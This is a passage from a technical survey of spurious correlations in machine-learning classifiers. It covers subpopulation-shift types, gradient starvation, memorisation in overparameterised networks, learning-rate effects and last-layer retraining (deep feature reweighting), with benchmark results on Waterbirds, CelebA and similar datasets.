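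Other theoretical work finds the same trade-off in more general settings. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2024) studies methods that make a representation independent of a sensitive attribute. It proves that when the training and test data follow the same distribution, such a method can't both remove attribute information that ERM would have used and keep everything useful for predicting the label. Removing that information is worthwhile only if the association between the attribute and the label is going to change. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression between reliance on the spurious feature and loss on test data from the training distribution.

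Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the training data are balanced. They analyse linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and removing a feature changes which one training produces. The new solution can even rely more on another spurious feature.

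### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Spurious correlation is only one of the four kinds of shift that Yang and colleagues distinguish. To separate them, they treat each input as a combination of core features x_core and attributes a. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

A classifier that fits the training data well learns three factors: the evidence from the core features, the evidence from the attribute, and the frequency of the class. The evidence from the core features is assumed to be the same in training and testing.

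Waterbirds shows how large the background and class-frequency factors can be. For a bird on a land background, the training background favours "landbird" over "waterbird" by about 18.9 to 1, and the class frequencies favour it by another 3.3 to 1. Together they give odds of 62.5 to 1, the ratio of the 3,498 landbirds to the 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds. A classifier that had learned these odds exactly would call the bird a waterbird only if the bird's own features favoured that answer by more than 62.5 to 1. In the test set, where the background is uninformative, 3.5 to 1 would be enough.

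Yang and colleagues distinguish the four kinds of shift by what goes wrong in the second and third factors. Their benchmark includes at least one dataset for each kind on its own.

| Kind of shift | Training data | Test data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value is much more common with one label than its overall frequency would suggest | Attribute and label are unrelated | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
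| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much rarer than another | Both are equally common | MultiNLI |
| Class imbalance | One class is much rarer than another | Both are equally common | MIMICNotes (predicting death from clinical notes) |
| Attribute generalisation | An attribute value is missing | It occurs | Living17 (animals of unseen subtypes) |

The definitions of the first two and the last hold the core features fixed, so they concern what the attribute adds to them.

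Predicting from core features removes the harm from a spurious correlation, since the second factor drops out. It doesn't help with class imbalance, which acts through P(y). Yang and colleagues trace the effect of attribute imbalance to the second factor, but if an attribute value is equally rare in every class, that factor equals 1 and doesn't affect the prediction. The harm must then come from having few training examples with that value. Attribute generalisation requires the independence to hold for attribute values absent from the training data, so that data can't confirm it. These differences fit the benchmark results of Yang and colleagues, in which the methods helped with some kinds of shift and not others.

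### Core features that differ between groups

The independence condition can fail even for a classifier that ignores the attribute. Suppose that in the Gaussian model the core feature has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in another. The core-only rule is then 84.1% accurate in the first group and Φ(0.5) = 69.1% accurate in the second, so its average accuracy changes with the mix of groups. In medical imaging, such differences can arise because breast or fat tissue can obscure what a scan is meant to show, and patients in some groups have more of it (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023, *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*).

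The severity of the disease can also differ between groups. If one group's patients tend to come to hospital later, their cases may be more severe and easier to see. A training method could force the features of sick patients to have the same distribution in both groups, but as Parikh and colleagues point out, the same feature value would then stand for a different severity in each group. The error rates would match because the network had discarded real differences in severity.

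Jones and colleagues distinguish differences in presentation like these from differences in prevalence (how common the disease is) and in annotation (how people label it). Mount Sinai's software counted possible pneumonia as definite, which creates an annotation difference if another hospital's labels are stricter. In that case, no choice of features can give equal accuracy at both hospitals, measured against the recorded labels, unless the errors happen to balance out.

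*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) gives a counterexample in which features satisfy the independence condition but still fail on new data. A core quantity c determines the label, which is positive when c is at least 0. The classifier's only inputs are x₁ = c + d and x₂ = d, where d is 1 in one training domain and 2 in the other. The values of c also differ between the domains, so that x₁ has the same distribution in both, ranging from 2 to 4 for positive examples and from −1 to 1 for negative ones. The rule "positive if x₁ is at least 1.5" classifies every training example correctly.

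That rule would stay correct on any mix of the two training domains, as the argument implies. But in a new domain with d = 0, the positive examples have x₁ between 0 and 2, so the rule finds only a quarter of them and its accuracy drops to 62.5%. Independence given the label may therefore not help in a new domain, even though it protects against a new mix of known groups.

The rule "positive if x₁ − x₂ is at least 0" is correct in all three domains, even though x₁ − x₂ does not satisfy the independence condition. The rule also uses x₂, which on its own only identifies the domain. A feature that looks purely spurious can therefore be necessary for interpreting the core feature, much as one needs to know the lighting to judge a colour. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives another example, in which the best representation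 depends on the attribute. That representation is at least as good as every fully independent one on all the test distributions considered, and better on at least one.

### Attributes that carry real information

Some attributes predict the label for lasting reasons. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and Petersen and colleagues mention that the shape and size of organs also vary with sex and age. Requiring a model to predict breast cancer at the same rate for men and women would force it to make errors.

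Independence given the label is a milder condition, because it allows the groups to differ in how often they have the disease. But when prevalence does differ, risk scores that satisfy the condition can't also be calibrated within each group, except in special cases. Calibrated means that, among patients with a predicted risk of 15%, 15% have the disease. In an invented example, a test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, in both sexes. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, a woman who tests positive has about a 15% chance of having it. If 0.01% of the men tested have cancer, a man who tests positive has about a 0.2% chance. Although the error rates are equal, a doctor who ignored the patient's sex would badly misread the result.

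Parikh and colleagues measured these drawbacks on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. In the main comparison, they removed half the positive examples from the group with lower prevalence (women, for the X-rays). They aligned the groups' feature distributions, either within each label or overall.

Aligning the features within each label reduced the gap in error rates on six of the seven tasks. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.08. The AUC never dropped by more than 0.03, but calibration generally got worse. In detecting fluid in the lungs, the gap between the groups' errors in average predicted risk rose from 0.01 to 0.07. On the tabular datasets, aligning the features overall lowered the AUC much more than aligning them within each label, by 0.07 to 0.19. These results are for approximate independence, because a separate classifier could still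 recover some information about the group from every representation.

Whether to use an attribute such as sex therefore depends on why it predicts the label. Jones and colleagues leave this judgment to experts in the field, who may know whether a difference in prevalence is physiological or reflects who gets tested. The training data may look the same in both cases.

### Who decides which features are core

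Formal definitions of a spurious feature tend to include this judgement. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines relevant features as those that solve the task "in the intended way". By that definition, a correlation can be spurious even if it exists in nature, like the one between waterbirds and water. The survey contrasts such natural correlations with those that arise only in a particular dataset, such as when a signature appears mostly on photographs of one class.

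Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, try to define robust and spurious features purely mathematically. They imagine an ideal dataset in which every combination of label and spurious variables is equally common. The robust features are the most compressed summary of the input that keeps everything useful for predicting the label on that dataset. A representation contains spurious features if it holds information that this summary does not determine. For example, knowing that an image shows a horse does not determine whether the background is a racetrack or a beach. The definition is exact, but someone has to list the spurious variables before constructing the ideal dataset, and any variable they omit can be classified as a robust feature.

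Bell and Wang raise a similar problem for definitions based on generalisation. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so if a feature had to work everywhere, all features would be spurious. A developer has to specify which changes the classifier should withstand. They illustrate relevance with a photograph of an angler posing with a catch, from the ImageNet class "tench", a kind of fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because "tench" is an available label and "angler" is not. They also found that 18% of the papers they reviewed judged correlations by whether a human would use them. Birdwatchers use habitat as evidence, so the background in Waterbirds might pass that test but fail the relevance test.

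Veitch and colleagues therefore call spuriousness a "problem-specific judgement". An app that identifies birds where its users usually find them would lose accuracy by ignoring the water, just as the core-only rule does at 95% agreement. But volunteers searching inland for seabirds stranded by a storm would need a classifier that ignores the water.

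## How ordinary training comes to rely on spurious features

Gradient descent, the usual way to carry out ERM, adjusts a network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss. An easily detected spurious feature lowers the loss on most examples early in training. Those examples then have so little loss that they barely influence the weights, so a core feature that would also have classified them correctly gets little further training. The minority examples still have a high loss, but a large network can lower it by memorising them individually.

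### Loss saturation and gradient starvation

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a network with a single score f(x). The margin of an example is m = y · f(x). It is positive if the prediction is correct, and it grows with the network's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

and in each step of gradient descent an example counts in proportion to the steepness of this curve:

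1 / (1 + e^m)

This weight is 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability (m = 0), 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. An example misclassified with the same confidence (m = −4) has a weight of 0.982.

Suppose that the background alone gives every landbird on land a margin of 4. These images then have less than 4% of their initial influence on the weights, including the weights that could detect the bird. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named the effect gradient starvation. They analysed a small network and a class in which every example contains one feature and a fraction q also contains a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network is at least 1 − δ confident on every example of the class. They prove that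 its confidence on an input with only the second feature is then at most

1 / (1 + e^(−qL)), where L = log((1 − δ)/δ)

L is the score that corresponds to a confidence of 1 − δ, so the rarer feature alone contributes at most a fraction q of that score. If q is 10% and training continues until the network is 99.99% confident, the network is at most 72% confident on an input that has only the rarer feature.

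The same team brightened all the dogs in a set of cat and dog photographs, darkened all the cats, and trained a standard deep network on them. The network classified every test photograph correctly when the test set was altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. This shows that its predictions followed the brightness. The team also concluded that the network had not learned features such as whiskers, but the experiment does not show this, because the representation may have contained other features that the last layer did not use.

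*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first in the training data weakens the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. The proof is for a linearised network, whose output is a linear function of its weights. This approximation suits very wide networks.

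A small experiment in the paper shows that the effect can be abrupt. A network with 500 hidden neurons learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the team shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

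Simplicity bias is the general tendency to fit simple patterns first, and often to stop there. It is often an advantage, because if the simple feature still works on new data, ignoring weaker ones protects the network against overfitting, as both papers on gradient starvation point out.

### How minority examples limit the starvation

A spurious feature that sometimes fails can't starve the core feature completely. Let a spurious feature s equal the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples and the opposite of the label in the remaining share λ. A classifier that uses only s, with weight w, has a margin of w on the majority and −w on the minority. Gradient descent increases w until the two groups pull on it equally hard:

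(1 − λ) / (1 + e^w) = λ / (1 + e^(−w)), which gives w = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

A core feature agrees with the label in both groups, so both groups pull it in the same direction. If the feature always equals the label, the total pull on it is 0.5 at the start of training and 2λ(1 − λ) once w has settled.

| Minority share λ | Margin at which w settles | Remaining pull on the core feature (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
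| 10% | 2.20 | 36% |
| 5% | 2.94 | 19% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.4% |

When minority examples make up 5% of the training data, as in Waterbirds, nearly a fifth of the initial gradient on the core feature remains after saturation, and half of the remaining gradient comes from the minority examples. In this simple model, saturation therefore slows the learning of the core feature but doesn't stop it.

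Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits, is often used to demonstrate starvation, but starvation isn't the only reason networks trained on it rely on colour. *Gradient Starvation* uses a version in which the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The colour matches the label in 90% of one part of the training data, 80% of the other part and 10% of the test data. ERM reached 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% on the test set, whereas a network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0% on the test set. Because of the wrong labels, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so minimising the average loss would favour colour even without starvation. Colour and shape together can't give more than 90% accuracy in either part of the training data, so the ERM network must also have memorised some examples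 to reach 91.1%.

The paper's own remedy tests the theory more directly. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the margins small and stops the gradients from vanishing. Test accuracy on Colored MNIST rose to 68.4%, although the team used the test data to help choose the settings. The new network had still learned the colour, and on images that contained only colour it scored 9.4%, the same as the ERM network. It did better on the full images because it had also learned the shape and was less confident in the colour. On CelebA, a variant with four tuned settings raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%.

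### Memorising the minority

A network with many more weights than training examples can usually fit every example, including those that contradict the rule it uses for the rest. It can fit these exceptions by memorizing accidental details of individual images, which don't help it classify new images from the same group.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured how reliance on spurious features depends on model size. They reweighted the training loss so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, their narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 87.6% in training and 74.4% on the test set. The wide networks fitted every training example, but their worst-group test accuracy fell below 40%. For Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a pretrained network.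 The best classifier used 90 combinations and reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while those large enough to fit all the training data reached 57.6% at most. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

These figures are for reweighted training. With plain ERM, the worst group did badly at every size, so increasing the size cancelled the benefit of reweighting. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* also studies the ERM solution separately from reweighted training.

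Sagawa and colleagues explain the result with a linear model. Once a model can classify every training example correctly, further gradient descent on the logistic loss brings it closer to the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest squared weights of all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Reweighting the groups does not change this classifier. In their model, each example also has its own random noise, and the classifier can memorise an example by putting weight on that noise. Every memorised example adds about the same amount to the squared weights, so training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples.

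Suppose a training set has 3,000 examples, 5% of them in the minority. The spurious feature has almost no noise, and the noisy core feature, taken from the earlier Gaussian model, is right 84.1% of the time. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorise the 150 minority examples. One based on the core feature has to memorise about 480 examples from all the groups. The spurious solution requires less memorisation, even though it fails on new minority examples.

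"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proves that if the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data and the spurious feature is clean enough, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. A reweighted model that has no noise features to use for memorisation can keep that error below one quarter. In the paper's simulations, increasing model size raised worst-group error only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was clearer than the core feature. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst group too.

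### Geometric and statistical skew

The memorisation argument depends on the core feature being noisy. In most photographs, however, the bird alone determines the label, so a classifier based on the bird would have little to memorise. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, therefore looked for failures in easier tasks, where the core features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and testing. Given the label, the core features are also independent of the spurious feature, which takes only two values in training.

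The simplest such task has one core feature, which equals the label, and one spurious feature. The max-margin classifier then ignores the spurious feature, however strong the correlation. But with real images, larger training sets are harder to separate. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, the length of the weight vector increased with the number of training images, probably because larger samples contain more unusual digits. Fitting the few minority examples with core features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset with them. They call this imbalance a geometric skew. Because the max-margin classifier minimizes the size of its weights, it uses the spurious feature for the majority and adds just enough of the core features to correct the minority.

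Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to fit the minority with core features alone, divided by the length needed to fit everything with them. If the spurious feature has the values +1 and −1, its weight w_s in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

For r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so every example whose margin was exactly 1 is misclassified. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on the weight approaches 0 and the reliance on the spurious feature disappears.

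The second cause, statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. In the simplest task, if the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, the first step increases the core weight by one unit and the spurious weight by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 units. The equations have an exact solution for the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss. The spurious weight settles at ½ ln 19 = 1.47, while the core weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the training time. After 1,000 units of time, the spurious weight is 24% of the core weight, and after a million units it is still 11%.

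In this example, the classifier still gets all four kinds of point right because the core weight is always larger than the spurious weight. The remaining spurious weight causes errors only if the spurious feature is stronger or the core feature is weaker in new data.

Nagarajan and colleagues also isolated the statistical skew in real networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change which classifier has the maximum margin, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature had to come from the training process. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects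 and animals.

### A theorem for the XOR problem

The proofs from 2020 are about linear classifiers, which can't learn new features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that can. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The other numbers are noise.

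The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by an output weight. Each training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network can't benefit from memorising them. This distinguishes the result from the explanations based on fitting a fixed training set.

Training goes through three phases, where η is the learning rate (the size of each step):

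1. In a very short first phase (Ia), the spurious weight of every neuron takes on the same sign as its output weight. From then on, each active neuron pushes the prediction towards the value of the spurious feature.
2. In phase Ib, which takes about log(log d)/η steps, the spurious weights grow exponentially. The core weights grow by a similar percentage per step, but an additional push on them is smaller by a factor of √d, so they fall far behind. By the end, the network's prediction simply equals the spurious feature on almost every input.
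3. Phase II takes up most of the training. The majority now has a large positive margin γ and the minority a negative margin of about the same size. The growth of the spurious weights slows down, and the growth of the core weights shrinks by a factor of roughly e^(−γ), which is gradient starvation again.

The theorem is that, after about (log d)/η total steps, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority as d increases. Without the spurious feature, the same number of steps would be enough to learn XOR. The theorem does not cover longer training.

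It also requires a correlation so extreme that the minority share λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. The proof needs the margin γ to grow to about log(log d), but the spurious feature stops growing when γ reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), as in the table above. With too many minority examples, this happens too early. LaBonte and Muthukumar need the condition only for phase II, so the spurious feature also dominates early in training when λ is constant. Because the condition describes a limit, a fixed dataset such as Waterbirds, with its 5% minority, neither meets nor violates it.

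For a constant λ, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, the spurious weights first overshot and then shrank when λ was large enough, and several neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. Larger networks with a high λ eventually reached perfect accuracy on both groups. The spurious feature never disappeared, and some neurons specialised in it while others specialised in the core feature. This division matters for last-layer retraining.

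The paper's formula for a single idealised neuron implies that, if the core weight starts at 0.01, it takes about 22 times as long to overtake the spurious weight when the minority makes up 0.1% of the training data as when it makes up 5%. The paper does not include a proof for the whole network.

### When a spurious feature is learned faster

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for which feature comes first. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. In a linearised network, the spurious feature is learned faster at the start of training if

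β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

The factor 2α − 1 is the majority share minus the minority share, the same difference that equaled 0.9 in the first step of gradient descent above. It scales down the spurious feature to account for the examples in which that feature points to the wrong label.

| Share of examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label | Discount factor | Strength needed, relative to the core feature |
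|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | more than 1.02 times |
| 95% | 0.90 | more than 1.11 times |
| 75% | 0.50 | more than 2 times |
| 60% | 0.20 | more than 5 times |

At 95% agreement, the spurious feature has to be only slightly stronger than the core feature for the model to learn it faster early in training, whereas at 50% agreement the model never learns the spurious feature faster, however strong it is.

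When the condition holds, the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example during an initial period of training. The majority losses are below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a network that gives both classes equal probability, and the minority losses are above it. An unusual bird on its usual background therefore has a lower loss than a typical bird on the wrong background. Several methods for finding minority examples without group labels use the fact that the network learns majority examples first.

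Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet50, a standard deep image network, on Waterbirds and recorded its scores for landbirds on land, using the full images, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The scores for the backgrounds levelled off much earlier than those for the birds. This result fits the theory but doesn't test the inequality, because they deliberately don't define "strength" precisely and so can't measure it in advance.

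### Large learning rates

How much a network relies on a spurious feature also depends on ordinary training settings. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained the same networks with different learning rates, generally until they classified all the training data correctly. Most of their datasets combine an easy spurious feature with a harder core feature. Double MNIST, for example, shows two digits side by side, and the label is the dimmer one. In MNIST-CIFAR, the label is an object in a photograph and the spurious feature is a handwritten digit. Minority examples made up 2.5% of the training data for Double MNIST and their version of Colored MNIST, and 10% for MNIST-CIFAR. In the test sets for these three, the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

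Accuracy on these test sets tended to rise with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracies across the rates tested.

| Dataset | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
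| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA (worst group) | Swin Transformer, pretrained | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The choice of learning rate has a large effect on deep convolutional networks such as ResNet18 and little or no effect on simple fully connected ones. On Colored MNIST, a bad choice alone can lower a ResNet18's score by 23 points. A new method compared with a poorly tuned baseline could appear to provide a gain that tuning the learning rate would have given.

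Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to confident mistakes. Large steps make the outputs grow quickly while the network still relies on the spurious feature. With margins of 4 on the majority and −4 on a 2.5% minority, the minority accounts for 85% of the total loss, and doubling both margins raises its share to 99.8%. The minority then dominates the updates, as if the data had been reweighted in its favour, and the large updates break up the parts of the network that detect the spurious feature. With small steps, the network can keep those parts and memorise the minority. Test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that the minority reached during training, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

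This result is in some tension with the penalty in *Gradient Starvation*, which reduced the reliance on spurious features by keeping the outputs small rather than letting them grow. Large outputs reduce the majority's influence on training and increase the minority's, so the outcome may depend on whether the network responds to the minority examples by learning the core feature or by memorising them.

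Other training settings also have this effect. On Colored MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues reached a best accuracy of 92.2% by varying the learning rate, 90.3% by varying the batch size, and 91.8% by using focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on large weights gave 94.3%.

### Pretrained networks and harder spurious features

The theorems describe linear, linearised or two-layer models trained from scratch. Many image classifiers instead start from a network pretrained on a large collection such as ImageNet, and its representation may already respond to both birds and landscapes. Training then determines how existing features are used as well as which new ones are learned, and none of the theorems covers this. Some of the explanations may still apply, since Sagawa and colleagues found the harmful effect of model size on Waterbirds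 using features from a pretrained network. The learning rate made less difference to the pretrained Swin Transformer than to most of the ResNets, but the dataset and optimiser also differed.

The theories of starvation and learning speed also assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a spurious feature weaker than the core feature could not dominate early training, however often it agreed with the label. In a rough check using the two versions of SpuCoSun, making the spurious object slower to learn raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by only about seven points. The objects may still have been easier to learn than the type of place, or the order of learning may not have been the main cause. In a geometric skew, for example, the size of the weights needed to fit each group matters instead.

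CelebA doesn't fit the condition's assumptions either. They require the spurious attribute to agree with the label in most examples of each class, so most blond people should be women and most others should be men, but only 48% of the non-blond people in the training set are men. LaBonte and Muthukumar add that real data may contain many competing core and spurious features, while their model has one of each. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* notes that it is still unclear what makes one feature of a natural image, such as a boat, harder to learn than another, such as the water behind it.

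## Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may lack the features needed to recognise the bird, or it may compute them and give them too little weight in the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for both faults and mostly found the second. Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the trained representation and fits a new last layer on held-out data in which every group is equally common.

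### Birds without backgrounds

The team trained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on normal images and on images of the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Normal test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
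| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained on no images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. On normal images, its accuracy in its worst group was below chance, but with the backgrounds removed it came within 1.5 points of a network trained on birds alone. Its representation therefore contained good bird features, which the background outweighed on normal images.

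The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned from those images that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scored just 75.2% on normal images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can disturb a classifier even without a spurious correlation in its training set, so the first column needs careful interpretation.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. One would expect this if the last layer adds up largely separate bird and background features. In that case, new weights could reduce the background's contribution and leave the bird's intact.

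The bird features may come from ImageNet rather than from training on Waterbirds. A new last layer reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy on a pretrained representation that had not been adapted to Waterbirds, and 92.9% on one that had. Without pretraining, the network reached only 53.9% with a new last layer, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn from. CelebA is better evidence that ERM itself learns core features, because a new last layer reached 85.0% there on a network trained from scratch, but only 73.1% on an unadapted ImageNet representation.

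### Dominoes and a core feature that ERM does not learn

The Dominoes datasets make the core feature much harder than the spurious one. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on each dataset. When the top half always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three.

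Blacking out the top half would not fully reveal what such a network had learned, because an empty half looks more like a 1 than a 0. The team therefore fitted a logistic regression to the frozen representation, using group-balanced data, and measured how well it recovered the label. When the correlation was 95% or 99%, the regression did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, it still worked well for digits and garments but not for vehicles.

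As a control, the team trained networks on the top halves only and then decoded the bottom half from their representations. Accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for garments and 61.4% for vehicles, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained on the full images with a 100% correlation did clearly better for digits (99%) but only about as well for garments and vehicles. The good result for garments is thus weak evidence that ERM had learned the core feature, since features learned for telling 0 from 1 do almost as well. For vehicles, the representation learned under a 100% correlation had little that a new last layer could use, but mismatched examples in 1% of the training data were enough to change that.

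On a version of Colored MNIST with five classes, the loss was more gradual. DFR scored 80.4% in the worst group when colour matched the class in 99.5% of the training images, and 77.3% when it matched in all of them. ERM scored 0% in both cases. Training without any correlation between colour and class gave 94.5%.

### The steps of deep feature reweighting

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the training set. This step needs no group labels.
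2. Remove the last layer, freeze the other layers and compute the representation of every held-out example. For a ResNet-50 it consists of 2,048 features. Rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Keep every held-out example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups. The Waterbirds validation set yields 133 images per group, or 532 in total.
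4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these examples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, step 4 minimises

(1/n) · [ log(1 + e^(−m₁)) + … + log(1 + e^(−mₙ)) ] + λ · ( |w₁| + … + |w_d| )

where mᵢ is the margin of example i and the w's are the weights of the d features. The strength λ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the validation data, chose the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on all of it.

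The L1 penalty can set weights to exactly zero. Suppose a feature has zero weight and a small change ε in this weight would lower the average loss by gε. The change would also add λε to the penalty, so if g is smaller than λ, the weight stays at zero. A squared (L2) penalty would add only λε², which is negligible for small ε, so almost every feature would keep some weight.

In a group-balanced sample, a feature that encodes only the background is as likely to be high for landbirds as for waterbirds, so its g is near zero and the penalty tends to set its weight to zero. The penalty also reduces overfitting. With 2,048 features and 532 images, some irrelevant features will match the labels by chance, and an unpenalised regression could use them to fit every image perfectly. Averaging the ten fits partly undoes this selection, because a feature normally drops out of the final classifier only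 if all ten give it zero weight.

Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA with the penalty, and 87.7% and 86.0% without it. ERM scored 74.9% and 46.9%, so most of the improvement over ERM did not depend on the penalty.

### Published results and ablations

The mean accuracies in the table weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Mean, ERM | Mean, DFR |
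|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Mean accuracy fell by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by 3.9 to 4.9 points on the other three datasets. Some loss is expected, as in the Gaussian model. In 2022 these worst-group results were competitive with those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

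The result depends on retraining with examples the network has not already learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced sample from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. The network had already fitted these examples, so their features differed from those of new examples in the same groups. In another version, the team left the minority groups out of the first training and used them only to retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA then reached 89.0%, although the CelebA images used to train the representation included no blond men.

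Retraining more of the network on the small balanced set did not help. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.7% after retraining the last residual block along with the last layer, and 35.6% after retraining all layers from scratch. A poor starting classifier did much less harm. With one choice of training settings, ERM reached only 24.1% in the worst group, but DFR raised the same network to 88.0%.

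### Retraining with fewer group labels

DFR needs a group label for every held-out example it might use, but developers may not know the groups in advance. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) therefore balanced only the classes, which requires no group labels. They compared three ways of sampling the held-out data, again using worst-group accuracy.

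| Held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (merged) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
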